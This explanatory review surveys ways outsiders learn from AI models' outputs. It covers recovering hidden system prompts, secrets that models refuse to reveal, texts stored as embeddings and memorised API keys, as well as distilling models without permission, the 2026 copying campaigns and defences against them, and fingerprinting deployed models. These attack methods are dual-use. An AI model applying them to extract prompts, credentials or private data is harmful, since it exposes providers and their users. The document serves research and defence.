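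Always picking the code with the highest score would favour rare codes, so the method divides the logarithm of each code's score by the number of candidates that share the code, and picks the code with the largest result. Suppose two candidates have code A, with a score of 0.5, and one has code B, with a score of 0.6. The results are −0.35 for A and −0.51 for B, so the method picks A. Over all possible keys, it picks A two thirds of the time, which equals A's share of the candidates. The watermark therefore doesn't change the mix of pictures on average, although any single key favours some codes.

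A company that marks its pictures by choosing among $N$ candidates can produce only a weak signal. Each candidate is an ordinary picture, so the detector flags it at the false-positive rate. The detector can flag the chosen picture only if it would have flagged at least one candidate, so the detection rate can't exceed $N$ times the false-positive rate. With eight candidates and a false-positive rate of 1%, the company would detect at most 8% of its pictures.

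Yossef and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's image API, using GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, 300 prompts and eight candidates per prompt. With a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of unmarked pictures, they detected 64.6% of marked ones. Eight candidates allow at most 83% at this threshold, and detection was lower partly because the eight pictures had only about 5.4 distinct codes on average. Averaging the scores of five pictures raised detection to 98.0% at the same false-positive rate. This might help decide whether an account that posts many pictures deserves a closer look, but it is far too unreliable to prove where a single picture came from.

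In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 16 candidates, the mark remained detectable after JPEG compression in at least 97% of the pictures where it had originally been detected, but in only 37% to 65% after various crops. Three watermarks that control the starting noise were detected in every unaltered picture in the team's comparison and don't require generating extra candidates, but only the provider could add them to a closed model's pictures.

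## Recovering hidden prompts, embedded documents and training data

A model's outputs can also reveal text that somebody meant to keep private. The text may be a prompt the model is following, a document that a company stores only as an embedding, or part of the model's training data.

### Traces of the prompt in token probabilities

Companies that build products on a language model usually place their own instructions, the system prompt, ahead of whatever the customer types. Customers don't see these instructions, but every token probability depends on them. If one hidden prompt is about wine and another is about beer, both replies may begin with "The", but the probability of "grape" as the first word might be one in 10,000 with the wine prompt and one in a million with the beer prompt.

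Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested how long a word in a text continues to affect a model's next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. When the word was far back in the text, the change barely affected the most likely tokens, but the full list of probabilities still differed at 16-bit precision. Much of the remaining information was in the unlikely tokens.

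The team then trained a second model, an inverter, to recover the prompt from the probabilities. They collected 2.3 million prompts and recorded the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary after each prompt. They cut each list of probabilities into 42 pieces, fed the pieces to T5, a small open language model, as if they were words, and trained T5 to write the prompt. On new prompts, the inverter recovered the exact text 27% of the time for the base model and 23% for the chat version. Many of its other answers were close, although it had trouble with names. For a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, it returned a similar question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

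The inverter worked poorly unless it had almost the entire list of probabilities, so the top 20 log-probabilities that some OpenAI models still return would be of little use to it.

### Using more of the reply

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with a method called PILS. A model's logits fill only as many dimensions as its width, so about 4,200 of Llama 2 7B's log-probabilities carry the same information as all 32,000. This lets the inverter use the probabilities from many steps of the reply instead of just the first. Later steps help because parts of the prompt that had little effect on the reply's first word often affect later ones. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable once the reply reached "fear".

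The table shows how many prompts each method recovered exactly.

| Type of prompt | Best earlier trained inverter, Llama 2 Chat | PILS, Llama 2 Chat | PILS, Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| Programming tasks | 16.9% | 60.5% | 21.6% |
| Requests from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.6% | 13.0% | 5.1% |

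The Llama 3 results use 32 steps of each reply and the Llama 2 results use 64, but this explains only part of the gap, because an inverter for Llama 2 Chat still recovered at least 45% of the instructions with 32 steps. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes it repeat less of the prompt.

System prompts, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover than ordinary instructions. On ordinary instructions to Llama 2 Chat, PILS scored 89 out of 100 on token F1, a measure of the word overlap between the original and the reconstruction. On two collections of system prompts it scored 38 and 34, and further training on 50 examples from each raised the scores only to 51 and 44.

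Training an inverter for a commercial model would also be very expensive. Nazir and colleagues estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo would require around 4,600 log-probabilities per step, so 16 steps for each of two million training prompts would take about 150 billion log-probabilities. An inverter trained on one model works badly on another. One trained on Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 38 on prompts to Mistral 7B, compared with 61 for a method that uses only text. The risk is therefore greatest for a product built on a known open-weight model, because an outsider can collect the training data on their own computers. Even then, the attack requires the product to reveal the log-probabilities of thousands of chosen tokens, which a provider can prevent by not offering logit bias.

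### Recovering prompts from text alone

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained an inverter to recover hidden prompts from ordinary replies. With 64 replies to the same prompt, it recovered 21% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, nearly as many as the 2023 method had recovered from full probabilities. It needed only 30,000 training prompts and four hours on one graphics processor. This result casts doubt on the view of Morris and colleagues that a provider could fully protect prompts by returning only text and setting the temperature to zero. However, the inverter relied on varied replies, which a temperature of zero would prevent.

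Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, reconstruct a prompt from only one reply. They train a model to write backwards, predicting each token from those that follow it, so that it can continue from the start of a reply into the prompt. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, their reconstructions had an average F1 score of 64. They also report an exact-match score of 65%, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those would have an F1 score of 100 and the average would be at least 65. For replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, the F1 score was only 12, although the reconstructions were similar in meaning to the original prompts.

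An outsider may want only the meaning of a hidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone copying an app needs only a prompt that produces similar behaviour, and *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a reconstruction with the same meaning as a leak. Models can also disclose their instructions in conversation. *Just Ask* (2026) concludes that current technology can't keep system prompts secret. Companies should therefore assume that customers will learn the contents of their system prompts, and leave out passwords and personal data.

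### Secrets that the model refuses to reveal

A model's replies can reveal a secret even when the model refuses to state it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight proprietary models random numbers to keep confidential. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the numbers. The researchers then sent harmless, unrelated requests and trained a separate decoder for each model to predict the number from its replies.

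At best, the decoders recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude and 44% from Gemini. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, they did no better than chance on numbers of four or more digits. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best combination of prompt and decoder for each model and tested it on only about 100 numbers.

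Fairoze and colleagues propose that the attack works because models avoid the value they have to protect. If an assistant guarding the number 47 writes many numbers but never 47, its absence is a clue. A stricter instruction can make the leak worse. With a one-line instruction, the decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than chance, but with a long confidentiality policy it got 64% of digits right. The attack works only if the outsider knows how long the number is and the instructions single it out as confidential.

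Inferring ordinary facts about a user was much less reliable. A decoder used routine messages written by Claude Opus 4.6 to predict whether 15 kinds of fact, such as a health condition, were true of the user. It detected 64% of the true facts but also reported 32% of the false ones as true. Even unreliable guesses could harm someone. The simplest safeguard is to give an assistant private information only when its task requires it.

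### Turning embeddings back into text

Some companies store embeddings instead of documents, partly for privacy, since nobody can read a list of numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this gives short texts little protection. Their method, Vec2Text, assumes that someone has obtained an embedding and can send texts to the encoder that produced it. It works as follows:

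1. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder embeds the guess.
3. A second model looks at the guess, its embedding and the difference from the stored embedding, and writes a corrected version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the embeddings match or stop getting closer.

For example, suppose the stored embedding is $(0.60, 0.80)$ and the first guess, "The patient arrived on Monday", has the embedding $(0.66, 0.75)$. If the corrected guess, "The patient left on Monday", has the embedding $(0.60, 0.80)$, the search ends. Real embeddings contain so many numbers that different texts almost never have the same embedding, so a match also confirms that the guess is right.

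Most of the accuracy comes from correcting the first guess. For 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, 41% of the passages were recovered exactly. Keeping several candidate texts in each round raised this to 92%.

The table also includes results from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, which applies Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders. A text of 60 to 80 characters is roughly 15 to 20 tokens.

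| Encoder | Texts | Length | Correction rounds | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 50, several candidates | 92.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 tokens | 50, several candidates | 60.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 50, several candidates | 8.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 60–80 characters | 5, one candidate | 24.5% |
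| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Instructions about health | 60–80 characters | 5, one candidate | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | General instructions | 60–80 characters | 5, one candidate | 18.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | Instructions about health | 60–80 characters | 5, one candidate | 31.6% |

Exact recovery becomes rare as texts get longer, but a failed reconstruction can still contain most of the words. The token F1 score for the 81-token passages was 84. The 2026 tests made far fewer corrections, so the lower rates for the newer encoders aren't evidence that those encoders are safer. Under those 2026 conditions, Vec2Text recovered only 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base, the encoder with the 92% result in 2023.

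Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. It recovered 26% of the extracts exactly and 89% of the full names.

### Embeddings from an unknown encoder

Vec2Text requires access to the encoder, so keeping an encoder private offers some protection. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) weakens this protection with vec2vec, a method that translates embeddings from one encoder's space into another's. It learns to map both sets of embeddings into a shared space, relying on similarities in how different encoders arrange texts, and doesn't need any text embedded by both. A thief could use it to translate stolen embeddings into the space of an encoder they can access.

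In one test, 99% of translated embeddings were closer to the correct text's GTR embedding than to any other candidate's, but their average cosine similarity to the correct embedding was 0.80. In the Vec2Text experiments with GTR-base, the first guesses had a higher average similarity, 0.91, and none matched the original text exactly. Text recovered from translated embeddings would therefore probably convey the subject and some details, but seldom the exact words.

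### When a vector database leaks

Many companies keep their embeddings in a vector database, often run by another firm. If a thief stole the embeddings of a million short instructions, made with text-embedding-3-small, and could recover 24.5% of the instructions, the thief would have about 245,000 of them word for word, apart from capitals and spacing. The thief could tell which ones were right by embedding each answer again and comparing the result with the stolen embedding. From longer passages, the thief would mostly get the subject, many of the words and probably some names.

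A company should therefore protect stored embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves, and treat a leak of the embeddings as a leak of the documents. A company that deletes documents to comply with a privacy policy but keeps their embeddings may still hold recoverable personal data.

Adding noise to the embeddings may make the original text harder to recover. In one test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount of noise reduced search quality by about 2% and cut a measure of overlap between the recovered and original texts to 13% of its former value. They describe this as a defence against naive attacks. An attacker who expected noise could train an inverter on noisy embeddings, and people copying image encoders have already learned to remove some of the noise. Applying the same secret rotation to all the embeddings would leave search results unchanged and stop Vec2Text from working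 directly, but a translator like vec2vec might undo the rotation.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Authors and publishers often want to know whether a company trained a model on their work. Membership tests try to determine this for a particular text, mostly by checking whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. However, a standard contract clause is predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on that contract, and one document among billions usually has little effect on the weights.

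Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *As If We've Met Before*, also blame overconfidence, since large models can assign high probabilities to texts whether or not they have seen them. Testers need examples of both seen and unseen texts to choose a threshold that separates them, but providers rarely disclose what they trained on. The team ran two older tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with equal numbers of seen and unseen texts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The tests were right between 50.0% and 53.2% of the time.

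Their own method, CopyCheck, uses the model's uncertainty to judge whether it has seen a passage. The API-only version prompts the model with ten differently worded versions of that question and reads the log-probabilities of the two permitted answers. It then sorts the passages into two groups, which removes the need for a threshold, and labels the group with less uncertainty as seen. This version's accuracy was 64.6% on the shortest passages and 68.8% on the longest. With access to the weights of two Llama models, CopyCheck distinguished seen from unseen books with an average accuracy of about 90%, weighting the two classes equally.

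An accuracy of 68.8% is too low to support an accusation. CopyCheck correctly flagged 67 of the 93 longest seen passages, but wrongly flagged 32 of the 93 unseen ones. At these rates, if a publisher tested 1,000 passages and 100 of them were in the training data, CopyCheck would flag about 72 of those 100 and 310 of the other 900. Fewer than one in five flagged passages would have been in the training data.

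The test may also partly measure a text's age. Researchers usually find texts that a model can't have seen by choosing ones published after its release, so a method can succeed by recognising recent subjects or events. Li and colleagues got similar results with seen papers from 2018 and from 2022, but both groups were older than the unseen papers, which were from 2023.

### Getting a model to reproduce training data

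Outsiders have much stronger evidence when a model reproduces a long, distinctive text that it couldn't plausibly have guessed. Access credentials such as API keys are a good test because they are long and random, and developers often leave them in public code by mistake. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories.

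In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported recovering API keys from three deployed systems using only the systems' text output. Qwen3-27B produced two keys for DeepSeek's service and one for Google's, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. The team found a public copy of every key on GitHub. For ethical reasons, they didn't test whether the keys still worked. In describing the experiment, they don't say whether the systems could search the web. A coding agent with web access might have looked the keys up instead of reproducing them from training data.

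These examples show that extraction is possible but not how common it is. In a controlled experiment, the team trained three open-weight models on code containing 100 keys from each of five services. Their method recovered an average of 35 to 49 keys per service, depending on the model. Rates would probably be lower for real training data, since these models had just been trained on the keys. Most of the plausible-looking keys the method produced were made up, and even for the services with the best results, only about a quarter were real.

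Failing to extract a text doesn't show that it was absent from the training data, because models can't reproduce most of the text they were trained on. They are much more likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in the data. Developers can reduce the risk of extraction by removing credentials and repeated passages before training. Deleting a key from GitHub doesn't remove it from a model that has already memorised it, so anyone who has exposed a key should cancel it and issue a new one.

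## Copying a language model's behaviour by training on its answers

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities, rather than a single piece of text such as a hidden prompt or a memorised key. It can acquire some of those abilities through distillation, which means training a second model (the student) on the ordinary answers of the first (the teacher).

Distillation is a standard technique. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. The disputes are about companies copying somebody else's model without permission.

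### From prompts to a surrogate

Suppose a company wants a small model that writes database queries as well as a large hosted one does. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Write or collect prompts that cover the skill, from simple requests to hard ones.
2. Send them to the teacher, save the answers and discard the bad ones, such as queries that don't run.
3. Take an existing open-weight model and train it to predict each saved answer, one token at a time, from the prompt and the tokens so far.
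4. Compare the student with the teacher on new prompts, and collect more examples wherever the student does badly.

*The distillation panic*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes developers also using strong models as teachers to judge which answers are better and to check a student model's work during training.

A teacher that revealed all its token probabilities would make step 3 more efficient. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, training would minimise

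$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_v p(v) \log q(v)$$

at every position in the answer. With text alone, the student sees only the token $y$ that the teacher happened to pick, and training minimises $-\log q(y)$.

Suppose the teacher continues "My favourite pet is a" with "dog", "cat" or "fish" at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The student's loss is 0.97 when calculated from the teacher's full probabilities. When calculated from a single sampled answer, it is 0.69 if the answer is "dog" and 1.39 otherwise, which averages 0.97. Training on sampled text therefore minimises the same loss on average, but the student needs many answers to learn that the teacher gives "cat" a higher probability than "fish".

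Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed that a student network can learn a lot from the small probabilities a larger teacher network gives to wrong answers. On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a small network trained on the correct labels made 146 errors. Trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74, while the teacher made 67. Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single bias, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because it had learned from the teacher's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3.

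Language-model APIs return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at best, so people who copy commercial models mostly train on text. Training on text does let them use a student model with a different token vocabulary.

Neither loss uses the teacher's weights. Training pushes the student towards the same text, but the student needn't compute it the same way, so it can have a different design and far fewer parameters. On a narrow task, it may need only a small part of the teacher's abilities. The student's size still limits how many facts it can store. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its abilities also depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

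### Style, knowledge and reasoning

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style. On tests of knowledge and skills that the training data barely covered, the copies did little better than the open models they were trained from.

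Imitation worked better when it targeted a narrow task. On factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model got 20% right before any imitation and 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. When the team trained it on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions instead, it got 27% right, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The team concluded that starting from a stronger base model would improve open models more than adding imitation data would.

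Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a student model more to learn from. A student that sees only "17 × 24 = 408" learns one fact, but if it also sees 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, it can learn a method that works for other numbers.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own model, R1. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it without R1's examples, using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1's size, solved 55.5% after training on R1's examples.

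Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its score on the same contest rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%), which is a large gain from so little data, even on such a small test. A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics that Qwen hadn't already seen, so most of the ability was probably there already, and the examples taught the model to use it.

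The 2023 warning about knowledge still holds, but the pessimistic conclusions about skills now seem too general. Both reasoning experiments started with stronger models than the researchers had in 2023, and both tested the kind of problem that the training examples covered.

Providers have since measured how much better a student learns from a model's exact reasoning than from summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 (Xu), gives Anthropic's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems. A student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found exact reasoning taught coding and defensive security better than summaries did. Summaries are worse for a copier, but a student trained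 on them can still be useful.

A distilled model can also improve on subjects that its training data barely covers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distilled models can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the training examples contain little about either. A possible explanation is that the student learns to reason more carefully in general, but Anthropic gives no figures for the effect.

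### Safeguards and unwanted traits

Anthropic also writes that the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with dangerous requests "do not transfer" to a distilled model. Its earlier *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says only that copies are "unlikely" to retain them, and gives an argument for this but no measurement.

Whether the student refuses harmful requests depends on which answers the copier collects and on any safety training the copier adds. A student learns to refuse from examples of refusals, and someone who collects answers about programming will collect very few. But Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew. Safeguards outside the model, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests, don't transfer to the student, so the copy's owner has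 to build them again.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up unwanted traits even when the text looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on these lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. A tendency to give harmful answers also passed through lists of numbers, even after the team had filtered them.

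The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that a student can learn the pattern in the numbers only if its base model is closely related to the teacher's. A Chinese laboratory training its own model on Claude's answers therefore probably runs little risk of this kind. Its model can still learn any bad habit visible in the answers, including Claude's mistakes.

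### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply. That month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

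Anthropic's September report covers seven laboratories and far more traffic.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
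| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The copiers mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning it collected from Claude to help train three versions of its Qwen models. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

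Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The material included companies' internal documents and working passwords, so customers' secrets reached Anthropic, a company they had never dealt with.

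Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, using network addresses, payment patterns and other account records. In one case the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check the attributions without them.

The American government made similar accusations in September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

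Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither model was available by then, and R1 first came out in January 2025. The agencies may have mixed up the dates of later versions. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists of models, but it doesn't refute the main accusation.

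OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models that month. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July and describes an attempt to extract the models' hidden reasoning. The operators worked entirely through interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or entering any database.

### The replies from China

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance.

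Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry didn't address any of the allegations about particular companies. As of 10 September, none of the companies was publicly known to have rebutted them either. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic and the American agencies also say. Their complaint is about fake accounts and the lack of permission, and defending the technique doesn't address either.

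### How much the copying contributed

The number of exchanges can't establish the American agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the February exchanges of two of the laboratories, mostly MiniMax's, came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at the corresponding stage of training, so the exchanges provided enough data to improve a model noticeably.

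On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have come to less than 4 billion tokens, so Claude probably contributed little to DeepSeek's ability at that point. The 12.1 million exchanges in July would come to 120 to 300 billion tokens. But many exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

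The newsletter also calls quantity a crude measure, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make a student worse. The experiments with R1 and Gemini show that reasoning examples can raise a score greatly, but the gain depends on a capable starting model, which the accused companies had to build by other means.

A fair test would train the same model twice, with and without the harvested data, and only the companies could run it. Without that test, the evidence supports little more than the claim that the data helps substantially with some skills. Anthropic has reasons to rate the effect highly, because it competes with these companies and argues in its February account that the copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

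### Defences and their cost to honest users

Providers rely mainly on technical defences, partly because ordinary answers are hard to protect as trade secrets, as the legal research institute LawAI explains. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement together, and Anthropic also uses several layers of defence.

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives copiers of the most valuable training data. Anthropic and OpenAI show customers at most a summary of the reasoning, and both have made it harder to trick a model into revealing the rest. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A student model can still learn something from the answers and summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After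 Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the copier trains the student further.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. Anthropic has also restricted how developers can edit a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, though it acknowledges on its support site that such editing has legitimate uses. The restriction began with new accounts, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone, and some developers have had to rewrite their software.

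Detection depends on patterns across many requests, because a single request usually looks innocent. Anyone might send a prompt asking for careful data analysis, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain as normal use. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract reasoning, and these wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Xu. At that rate, a million honest requests could include up to a thousand blocked by mistake, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September.

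A provider can also alter its answers so that a student model learns less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this by changing the probabilities used to sample the teacher's tokens, favouring tokens that would make a student worse. However, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the leading methods of this type also made the teacher much worse, and proposes rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. It also considers watermarks that would be detectable in a student, and notes that earlier ones produced enough false positives for a copier to deny having copied the model.

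The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers only for suspected copiers. This spares most customers, but it can harm those wrongly suspected more than blocking them would, because a developer whose request fails knows that something is wrong, while one who gets a subtly altered answer may build on it. Honest researchers who send thousands of similar prompts to test a model would be among the most likely to be mistaken for copiers, and their measurements would be wrong without their knowing it.

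Verifying accounts makes it harder to run thousands of false ones. Anthropic asks users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and bans those who fail. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. Honest users who come under suspicion also have to hand over identity documents. Some intermediaries have saved and sold conversations that real customers had with Claude through another company's app, which identity checks don't prevent.

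Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from "early evidence" that the new measures have cut the data that copiers harvest by about 90% to 99%. The estimate covers only copying that Anthropic knows about, so the true reduction may be smaller. The remaining data could also still be useful to copiers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the cut applied evenly, 30,000 to 300,000 a day would still get through. At that rate, a copier would need three days to four weeks to collect as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its student models from R1.

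The measures cost Anthropic money too, because copiers are paying customers. Xu reports that the company has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. Anthropic warns that copiers will move to less protected models unless other providers adopt similar measures, but a provider that does nothing keeps the income from copiers. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, had already concluded in July that the United States would not win the contest with copiers, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

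## Identifying the model behind a service and testing whether it has changed

The customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek who, according to Anthropic, received Claude's answers had no direct way to know it. Customers more often worry that a provider is saving money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or by storing each weight with fewer bits, a technique called quantization.

An outsider may want to know which known model a service is running, whether it is the one the provider promised, or whether it has changed since last month. To identify the model, the outsider compares its answers with those of many candidates. Checking whether it is the promised model requires only a trusted copy of that model, and detecting a change requires only the service's own earlier answers.

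### Questions that tell models apart

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models can name themselves correctly and that some give the wrong name. OpenChat 3.5 claims to be ChatGPT, probably because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models usually claimed to be Meta's Llama when instructed to.

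LLMmap instead identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. A useful question draws different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, regardless of its system prompt or temperature. Pasquini and colleagues wrote some candidate questions themselves, had ChatGPT write more, and searched the pool of about 50 for a set that worked well together.

Some candidate queries are about the model itself, such as how large its training set was. The answers are often made up, but they differ between models. "Who created you?" was the most reliable of the identity questions. Harmful requests also work well, because models word their refusals differently and refuse regardless of their other instructions. Other candidates mix several languages or have an obvious expected answer, such as "Is climate change real?" Strings of random characters reveal little on their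 own but can help when combined with other queries.

A feature encoder turns eight questions and their answers into embeddings. A small network with about 8 million trainable parameters combines the eight pairs and predicts which of 42 model versions gave the answers. The training data came from many simulated applications with different system prompts and sampling settings, including some that retrieve documents before answering. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time.

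This classifier always outputs one of its 42 models, even if the true model isn't among them. A second version of LLMmap instead returns a signature of 384 numbers, and is trained so that signatures from the same model are close together and those from different models are far apart. Users can add a new model by storing its signature, without retraining the network. A signature far from all the stored ones suggests an unknown model, but the user has to choose the distance threshold.

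### "Random" numbers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

Bruckner tested 165 models with ten such requests, including a colour, a city and a coin flip, in four languages. Each combination of request and language gives a distribution of answers. The method compares two models' distributions $P$ and $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

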